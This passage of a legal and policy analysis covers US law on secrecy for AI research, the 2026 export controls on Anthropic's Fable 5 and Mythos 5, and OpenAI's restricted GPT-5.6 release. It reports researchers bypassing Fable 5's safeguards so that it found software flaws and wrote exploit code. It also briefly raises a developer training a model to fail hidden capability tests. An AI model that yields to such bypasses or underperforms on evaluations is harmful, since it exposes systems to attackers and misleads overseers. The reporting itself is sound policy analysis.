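| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Perhaps, in dealings with foreigners | Mostly exempt if published as information | Perhaps, in dealings with foreigners |
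| Export controls | Can restrict transfers abroad and some sharing with foreigners at home | Can cover unpublished technical knowledge | Can cover controlled technical data |

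## Would the US Constitution allow a secrecy law for AI research?

A law that banned private researchers from publishing their AI work would probably violate the First Amendment. Courts would be more likely to uphold a law that controlled model weights, or one that briefly delayed a few dangerous papers under a judge's supervision. These are predictions, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech.

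If Congress clearly gave a named agency the power to make some AI research secret, that would answer the objection that no statute authorises the restriction, a concern Justice White raised in the Pentagon Papers case. Challengers would then have to rely on the Constitution.

### Is AI research speech?

**Research papers** are the easiest case for free-speech protection, because they explain ideas to other people. Mark and Scher think a court might protect company research somewhat less than academic research, but this is doubtful. The Supreme Court gives less protection to *commercial speech*, which means speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) points out that speech does not lose protection because someone distributes it for profit.

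**Training code** is written mostly in Python, which programmers can read, so it resembles the encryption source code in the Bernstein and Junger cases. But a computer can also run it, and courts have often upheld restrictions on code for that reason. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. Mark and Scher also describe an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. The judge let the prosecution continue despite the engineer's argument that code is speech.

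**Weights** have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly tell a machine what to do. Even a skilled engineer can't read billions of numbers and see what they mean. Raw scientific data is just as unreadable and arguably still deserves protection, but Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run a model, not to study it.

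Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would. This exception seldom applies while people can reach models through the cloud. The second exception is for someone who posts weights as a protest against AI regulation, but the government could still win that case by showing an important reason for the ban that is unrelated to the message.

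Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion, but their comparison of weights with object code has little legal force because the *Bernstein* judges did not rule on object code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open. Even if weights are not speech, the government might not be free to restrict them. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate open-weight models.

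Scholars disagree most about whether the First Amendment protects model **outputs**. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a model answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer did not choose the answer and may know nothing about the subject, and the user asked because they did not already know the answer. On this view, an AI company does not speak through its model, just as parents do not speak through their children.

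Volokh and his co-authors agree that the model has no rights, but they rely mainly on the rights of the people who read its output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required Americans to ask the post office for communist propaganda from abroad before it would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not those of the foreign governments that had sent the propaganda. Users also write with AI models, and Volokh and his co-authors compare the models to cameras, which the First Amendment protects as tools for making speech.

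Salib accepts that readers have rights but thinks they are weak when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Court ruled against them because officials had a legitimate reason for the refusal. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, dismisses the decision as a special rule for immigration. Salib replies that the Court was just as lenient toward the government in 1974, when California stopped journalists from interviewing particular prisoners. He reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.

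*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) defends the developer's rights as well. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. Barthold argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse.

Judges have barely begun to consider these arguments. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. The company invoked the First Amendment, as *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) recounts. The trial judge said she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

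This dispute would matter less for a research secrecy law than for a law about what chatbots may say. A scientist who adopts a paper's argument and publishes it is speaking, even if a model wrote the first draft. Salib's theory would mainly help the government stop a model from explaining a secret method to its users.

### Which test would a court apply?

The answer depends on what the law restricts and when.

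| Restriction | What the government would probably have to show |
|---|---|
| An order not to publish a paper | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage, the test usually drawn from the Pentagon Papers case |
| Punishment after publication, because of the paper's content | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it (*strict scrutiny*) |
| A limit on code or weights because of what they do when a computer runs them | An important interest, and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary (*intermediate scrutiny*) |

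Government lawyers would prefer intermediate scrutiny, so they would argue that the law targets what a training method does, not what its authors say. This argument works for model weights and may work for code. It hardly works for a paper, which has an effect only through what readers learn from it. A law that banned papers about training methods but not papers about tax policy would also single out a subject, which normally leads to strict scrutiny.

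The government could try to avoid the rule against prior restraints by punishing authors after they publish. Mark and Scher note that a "classified" label restrains nobody until the government enforces it. But courts would still apply strict scrutiny to the prosecution, and a public trial might reveal the secret.

Some laws survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban that stopped an American group from teaching two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Court did not require proof that either organisation planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could justify controls on AI before a disaster happens.

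*Holder* supports a ban on coaching a hostile government's AI laboratory more strongly than a ban on publishing a paper that anyone can read. The Court stressed that the group could still speak and write freely about the two organisations, as long as it did not work with them.

#### Could a licensing system survive?

Congress might instead require researchers to get permission before they publish. That is still a prior restraint, but courts sometimes accept one with strong procedural safeguards.

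The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because Maryland set no time limit for the censors and left it to the cinema owner to sue if they refused. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from this and related cases:

1. The law must set clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
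2. Officials must decide promptly.
3. Applicants must be able to get a court's review.
4. The government must justify a refusal; the applicant does not have to justify speaking.

The Invention Secrecy Act would be a poor model for an AI secrecy law, because its screening list is secret and the inventor has to petition against an order. A "born secret" rule would be worse, because researchers would have to stay silent without any official decision for a court to review. Admiral Inman's 1979 proposal for cryptography would be a better model, because it included court review.

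The first requirement is difficult to meet if the standards are secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing AI models. If Congress wrote a licensing law with secret standards, researchers could not tell which papers they had to submit.

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though weights may not be speech. This is a sensible precaution, because the law could then survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

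But even an agency that followed a clear rule, refused permission within a week and had a judge review the refusal would have to prove that a research paper was dangerous enough to suppress. Maryland's censors could lawfully ban only films that the First Amendment did not protect, such as obscene ones, and the safeguards existed to stop them from banning anything else. No court has put AI research in an unprotected category.

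### Could the government show direct and irreparable harm?

In the *Progressive* case, nobody disputed that a hydrogen bomb would be dangerous, so the judge had to decide only whether an article would help a country build one. A government that wanted to suppress an AI paper would have to prove both that a model built using it would be dangerous and that publishing it would make such a model more likely.

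The evidence on the first point has changed quickly. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and they thought a court would want hard evidence. Since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, government lawyers have been able to demonstrate serious hacking abilities to a judge using an existing model.

That evidence is about a model, however, and a paper is several steps away from a model. Suppose a paper explains how to train models with half the usual computing power. Before anyone is harmed, a reader must obtain the chips and data, make the method work, train a capable model, and use it in an attack that defenders fail to stop. The same method would also help hospitals, chemists and the people who defend computer networks. Justice Stewart wanted to be sure that disclosure would cause direct damage, which is hard to be sure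 of when the damage depends mostly on other people's decisions.

The AI paper might be more dangerous than Morland's article because it could be put to use sooner. A country with Morland's article still needed years to build the industry for a hydrogen bomb, but a rival laboratory that already owns a large data centre might use a new training method within weeks. The damage would also be hard to reverse because readers would already know the method.

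Officials could strengthen their case by training two small models with the same data and computing power, using the new method on only one, and comparing how well each attacks a test network. A large difference would connect the paper to a specific danger much better than a general warning about AI would. Their lawyers would still have to persuade a judge that the result would hold for large models.

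They would also have to show that secrecy would make a difference. An order to one laboratory prevents little harm if several others are about to discover the same method. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, argued in 2026 that other developers were already closing the gap with Anthropic's Mythos-class models. It also cited security experts who wanted the best models so they could find flaws before attackers did.

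Working instructions for attacking a flaw that power companies have not yet fixed would be a closer match for the troopship's sailing date. An attacker could use them the same day, and the secrecy could end once the companies repaired their systems, because the instructions would then lose most of their value. Few papers on training methods have both of these features.

### Would the government have to pay?

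AI companies protect many of their methods as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it takes them.

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to sell its pesticides. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and to use the data when it considered competitors' products. The Court held that this could be a taking of data that Monsanto submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but that the government owed nothing for data submitted without that promise.

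A secrecy order does the opposite of what Monsanto complained about. A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it, and an order to keep it secret preserves that advantage. Whether the government owes anything would therefore depend on what else it forbids or demands:

- **A ban on publishing** would probably not be a taking, because the company could still use the method and sell access to its models.
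- **A ban on selling or licensing the method** would cost more, but the company might still lose. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of objects made with eagle feathers, since their owners could still keep and display them.
- **A ban on using the method** would give the company a much better claim. But during the Second World War the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for other mining, and the Court held in 1958 that it owed the owners nothing.
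- **An order to hand the method to a competitor** would be closest to *Monsanto*, because it would destroy the secret.

Congress might try to avoid paying by requiring disclosure in exchange for permission to sell a model. *Monsanto* supports this for pesticides, whose makers knew the conditions when they applied. But in 2015 the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit that could justify taking part of a farmer's crop. A court would have to decide whether to treat permission to sell an AI model as such a benefit, as with dangerous pesticides, or to follow the raisin case.

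The Damnjanovics settled for $63,000, but the sums for an AI company could be much larger. If a method cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run by 30 percent, a ban on using it would cost the company $300 million per run, a loss it would avoid if the order banned only publication. EFF wrote that the Pentagon's attempt to stop government business with Anthropic would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, even though that measure did not restrict its methods.

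AI companies could also prove their losses more easily than most inventors under patent secrecy orders, because they have customers, investors and records of their training costs. But a strong claim would not stop the order, because the Court held in *Monsanto* that a company generally can't block a taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. The Fifth Amendment would make some kinds of secrecy expensive for the government, which might influence Congress more than it would influence a judge.

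### A worked case

Suppose researchers at a private laboratory discover a training method that gives a model the same hacking ability with a tenth of the computing power. They used no government money or classified information. The laboratory wants to present the method at a conference, but an agency acting under the new law orders the laboratory and its staff not to.

The government's best argument would be for a short, narrow order. The government would show the judge experiments that confirmed the tenfold saving, along with intelligence that a hostile state had the chips to use the method but had not discovered it. It would ask for six months, so that software companies could use the best existing models to find and fix flaws in their software before the method was published. The laboratory could keep using the method and announce that it existed, but would have to withhold the details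 others need to copy it. The agency would go to court within days and carry the burden of proof. An unnecessary order would delay the paper by six months, whereas a dangerous method could not be taken back once it was published.

The laboratory would reply that its researchers want to explain their own discovery, which makes this a stronger case for free speech than the Pentagon Papers. It would argue that any harm depends on what a foreign state chose to do after reading the paper. The method would also help defenders, and if another laboratory published it next month, the order would have silenced only the people who found it first. The government could instead protect the public by helping companies repair their software or by controlling access to dangerous models, neither of which requires silencing anyone. And if a tenfold saving justified secrecy, officials could justify it for almost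 every important advance in AI.

Under existing law, the laboratory should defeat an order with no end date. The outcome for the six-month order is harder to predict. It answers most of the procedural objections, and a judge who feared a catastrophe might side with the government, as Judge Warren did in 1979. But Stewart's test requires near certainty of direct damage, and even this evidence shows only that an attack would become cheaper to prepare.

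A court might never hear a challenge to a secrecy order, because many companies would rather keep a valuable method secret than sue to publish it. Their researchers could find it hard to sue, since their confidentiality agreements would forbid publication even if a judge struck down the order. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asked in June 2026 who outside the AI laboratories would have standing to bring First Amendment cases about frontier AI. A university scientist might have standing if they discovered the same method independently, had signed no such agreement and received an order of their own.

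## How did the US government restrict frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government limited who could use two companies' newest models. An export control directive led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, and OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers. By August the government had also written a framework for reviewing models before release, but has refused to publish it. None of these measures stopped anyone from publishing AI research or saying that a model existed.

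### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary review of new models, on 2 June. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory the review should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer can:

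- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The threshold also measures only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone grow a virus.

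One clause of the order rules out a mandatory licence for releasing new models, but it applies only to the section it appears in. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

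At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which covered transfers of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

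Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The directive therefore barred, for example, a German engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa, but not a German colleague with a green card. Anthropic could apply for licences, but it had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality when they logged on. It shut off both models for everyone, within ninety minutes according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules.

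#### Why did the government act?

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later learned that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

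Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that withdrawing models over bypasses this narrow would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It then gave the same task to eight other models. All of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a rival Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

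Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named models that others could try themselves. If the results are right, turning off Fable 5 did not stop anyone from doing what the Amazon researchers had done. The government's better argument is that someone might next have found a way to bypass the safeguards completely. Only those safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a complete bypass would have given the public the more dangerous model, though nobody had reported one.

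More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Some observers suspected the government of acting on a grudge, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models from other companies. The government's request to OpenAI later that month weakens this suspicion, though the request was much gentler than the directive.

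#### How did the controls end?

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with its foreign employees, or with organisations named in an annex and their foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained under the controls. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a second letter on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 had been unavailable to the public for 19 days.

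Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the testing, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work. But Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw and DW reported, linked the end of the restrictions to Anthropic agreeing to address security risks and cooperate with the government. So Anthropic accepted much of the "voluntary" review while the government was keeping the company's main product off the market.

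The Commerce Department seems to have made the original decision largely on its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

### How can export law reach a model that stays in the United States?

Export law covers know-how as well as goods, and it can apply inside the country. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Boston, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a *deemed export*. The rule applies when someone *releases* technology or source code to a foreigner, so the legality of the directive depends largely on whether letting a foreigner use a model releases either one.

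The government could try to control three different things.

**The weights** fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers and ordinary users never see them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that these employees could include the researchers needed to fix a safety problem.

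**The answers** do reach users. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory supports controlling particular answers, but it is a poor basis for stopping a Canadian from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as planning a holiday, unless the company's filters are so weak that only a full ban would work.

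The directive cut off **access**, which is the hardest of the three to defend. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Someone who sends a model a question and gets a reply looks much like any other cloud customer.

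Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through its replies. In *distillation*, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. However, the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is difficult to see why distillation should make every conversation with a model a release.

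The two provisions that Lutnick cited raise further doubts. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which fits the subject of the directive. The other covers military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the directive applied to foreigners of every nationality. Lutnick's later letter mentioned "diversion risks", which suggests that the department feared a harmless customer might pass the model on to a hostile one, but the same reasoning could justify restricting almost anyone's access to almost any product.

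Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely available. But it would have been hard to argue that the model was widely distributed while also making its best argument, that users never receive the model. The exemption suits an open-weight model much better.

Before 2026, the government had applied export controls to AI mainly by restricting chips. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown called the extension of export controls to model access unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Even the encryption rules of the 1990s had applied to programs that customers received and ran themselves.

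The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. It argued that using a model through the cloud is not a release, and that the president's emergency economic powers don't cover a model's answers because those answers are informational materials. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave it grounds to argue that a judge had nothing left to decide.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

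The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without a legal order. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the model to approved partners before a wider launch. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Its source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

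OpenAI complied. It began the limited preview with 20 partners on 26 June, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. Nobody outside the government seems to have known how it chose which customers to approve. OpenAI executives said they sent officials a list of customers and received feedback, but could not share details of how the White House made its decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

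OpenAI cooperated, but it objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

That judgement proved right. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after a staged release of 13 days, nearly as long as the controls on Anthropic had lasted.

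The two sides described the ending differently. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### The framework that the government won't publish

The agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, according to the White House. On 3 August an official declined to tell reporters what it contained. The official accepted that its contents were unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that several large technology companies went to Washington on 4 August to see it. Companies that officials had not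 invited would have to decide whether to take part in a process they had not seen.

Officials defended the secrecy on national security grounds and said that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests themselves. But he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

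Chilson's distinction is sensible. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to fail them and so stay below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn from them which abilities worried the NSA. Neither danger arises from publishing how long a review takes, who decides or how a company can object.

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It also asked who was taking part and what law the government was relying on. It sued four agencies on 1 September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump on 9 September to release the text.

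The first release came in mid-September and ran to 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from it except that two White House technology officials had joined the discussion.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that ONCD had to provide, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

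- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May. The government identified this as the record about its legal authority, and withheld it partly as confidential legal advice.
- Another 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

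The dates of those emails show that officials were still clearing customers for early access more than two months after the public launch of GPT-5.6, so the arrangement had outlasted the June emergency.

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, although the official had called it unclassified in August. Agencies may have classified some or all of it afterwards, or the official may have been careless. The government has a stronger case for secrecy here than it would with a company's research, because it wrote the framework and can classify its own work. It gave a different reason for withholding the partners' names, saying they came from confidential customer lists that the AI companies had supplied.

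### What exactly was secret?

The secrecy mostly covered the government's own decisions.

| | Could the public find out? |
|---|---|
| That the models existed, and what they could do | Yes. The companies announced them and published test results |
| AI research | Yes. None of these measures restricted it |
| The directive of 12 June | Mostly. Anthropic described it the same day, and the press printed the letter four days later |
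| The threshold for a covered frontier model | No. The order made the testing process classified from the start |
| The framework | No. Officials showed it to selected companies |
| Which customers officials approved, and why | No |
| The legal authority for the framework | No |

An inventor under a general secrecy order usually can't describe the invention even to employees. But OpenAI published GPT-5.6's prices and hacking test scores and described its safeguards on the day the limited preview began. Anthropic publicly criticised the directive within hours of receiving it and later explained in detail why it thought the bypass was minor.

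The directive interfered with research inside Anthropic. Until 26 June, the company needed a licence to let its foreign employees use Mythos 5, and until 30 June it needed one for Fable 5. But the directive limited access to a product, and those employees remained free to write about what they already knew.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Many critics consider the restrictions a licensing system, whatever the government calls them. Conner describes the system as "de facto" licensing, and Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products and who may use them. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order voluntary in form but with mandatory implications.

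The June directive to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement, so the description is literally correct in that case. Lutnick said afterwards that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement a week later that companies need no permission.

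OpenAI's case is less clear. No law stopped it from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and it had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. But OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. If Sacks's account is accurate, officials started with a request in that case too, and imposed the export control only after Anthropic refused. Any developer that heard this would have reason to treat the next request as an order.

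An openly mandatory system might suit developers better in some ways. A licensing law would normally set out standards, a deadline and a right of appeal, whereas the order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the June directive met none of those conditions. Others oppose the government having this power at all. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" to use on American AI laboratories whenever someone reports a flaw.

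### Bills that would let the government block a release

Congress has considered several ways to give this power a firmer legal basis, but none had become law by early December 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, months before the Anthropic dispute. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology through the cloud. Rozenshtein takes it as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. Senator Mark Warner's bill would replace the voluntary review with a compulsory one (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

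Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared three other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The company has promised to revise parts of it.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act (Senator Warner) | Make NSA review mandatory, with penalties |
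| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Let the government block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
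| Anthropic's draft | Let the government block a model if it shows a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

Schiff's MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in who has to act first. The MONITOR Act would make a developer wait for approval, while Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court and prove its case, which is closer to what judges demand when a law restricts speech. Safety advocates thought the draft too weak. Its standard of an "imminent" catastrophe is hard to meet for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet, and on the evidence made public in June, the government would probably have failed to meet it for Fable 5.

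## Would compulsory secrecy work for AI, and should it be tried?

Compulsory secrecy could probably delay the spread of a new AI method by months, but it is unlikely to keep one secret for years. Tens of thousands of people may have the relevant skills, other developers catch up quickly, and the experiments behind a new idea can be too small for anyone to notice. A short secrecy order makes sense when defenders can use the delay, for example to fix software before attackers learn how to break into it. A lasting ban on publishing AI research would do much more harm and probably achieve little.

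### Who has proposed it?

The best-known claim that officials were willing to classify AI research comes from two investors who opposed the idea. On a July 2024 podcast endorsing Donald Trump, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said they had warned the Biden White House that regulating AI as a technology could mean banning some kinds of mathematics. In an account he called "verbatim", Andreessen said he was told that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research "vanished", and that it could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction" (Fortune, 2024).

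Horowitz remembers a milder exchange, in which an official claimed a power without threatening to use it. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, recorded in February 2026, he recalls telling the official that restricting models meant outlawing parts of mathematics. The official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and added that the government had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s.

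Neither investor seems to have named the official, and no official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark. OpenAI's Sam Altman disputed a related claim by Andreessen, that the administration wanted to leave AI to a few large companies under government control. "I don't think it's true", he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman had met officials alongside other AI companies and had heard no such plan, but his denial did not cover the remark about physics.

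The remark is historically inaccurate, whoever made it. The Atomic Energy Commission lifted secrecy from most physics research in 1948, and the research that remained secret continued in government laboratories. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to submit reports but did not classify any research.

Other people have argued for secrecy openly. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, wants to stop China from stealing American AI. Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, so he does not propose it lightly. He would sort models into three tiers:

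- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate models would have to publish information and run safety tests, while the state enforced secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets. Their developers would need data centres that the government audits and staff with security clearances.

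Arnold relies partly on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found serious weaknesses at leading laboratories. It described an attack in which hackers could work out a small model's design from the power its hardware used. This is a good argument for better security but a weaker one for classification, because a secrecy label does not stop a spy from measuring a chip's power use.

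The most sweeping proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than people because it fears human extinction. *Article VIII* of its 2025 draft treaty defines five kinds of "Restricted Research":

1. Better methods for building frontier models or using them efficiently.
2. Ways to train models across scattered computers or on consumer hardware.
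3. Approaches to AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
5. Better designs for those chips.

An international agency would label each activity either Controlled, meaning governments must monitor it, or Banned. Countries could not fund, teach or publish Banned research. The agency could change the definitions as circumstances changed. The draft's notes discuss the Atomic Energy Act and the *Progressive* case, but the treaty would go further than the "born secret" rule by forbidding people to do the research as well as share it.

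### Three aims that need different secrets

What a government must hide, and from whom, depends on its aim. Arnold wants to deny a rival access to the technology, and MIRI wants to slow everyone's AI development. A government might also want to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists.

| Aim | Who must not find out | What must stay secret | What could still be public |
|---|---|---|---|
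| Deny a rival country | Laboratories with large data centres and skilled engineers | Weights and training methods | What models can do, and how safe they are |
| Prevent misuse | Anyone, including people with little money | Weights, dangerous answers, and cheap ways to make public models more dangerous | Methods that work only in a very large training run |
| Slow development | Every developer, at home and abroad | New methods, which developers must also stop using | What existing models can do |

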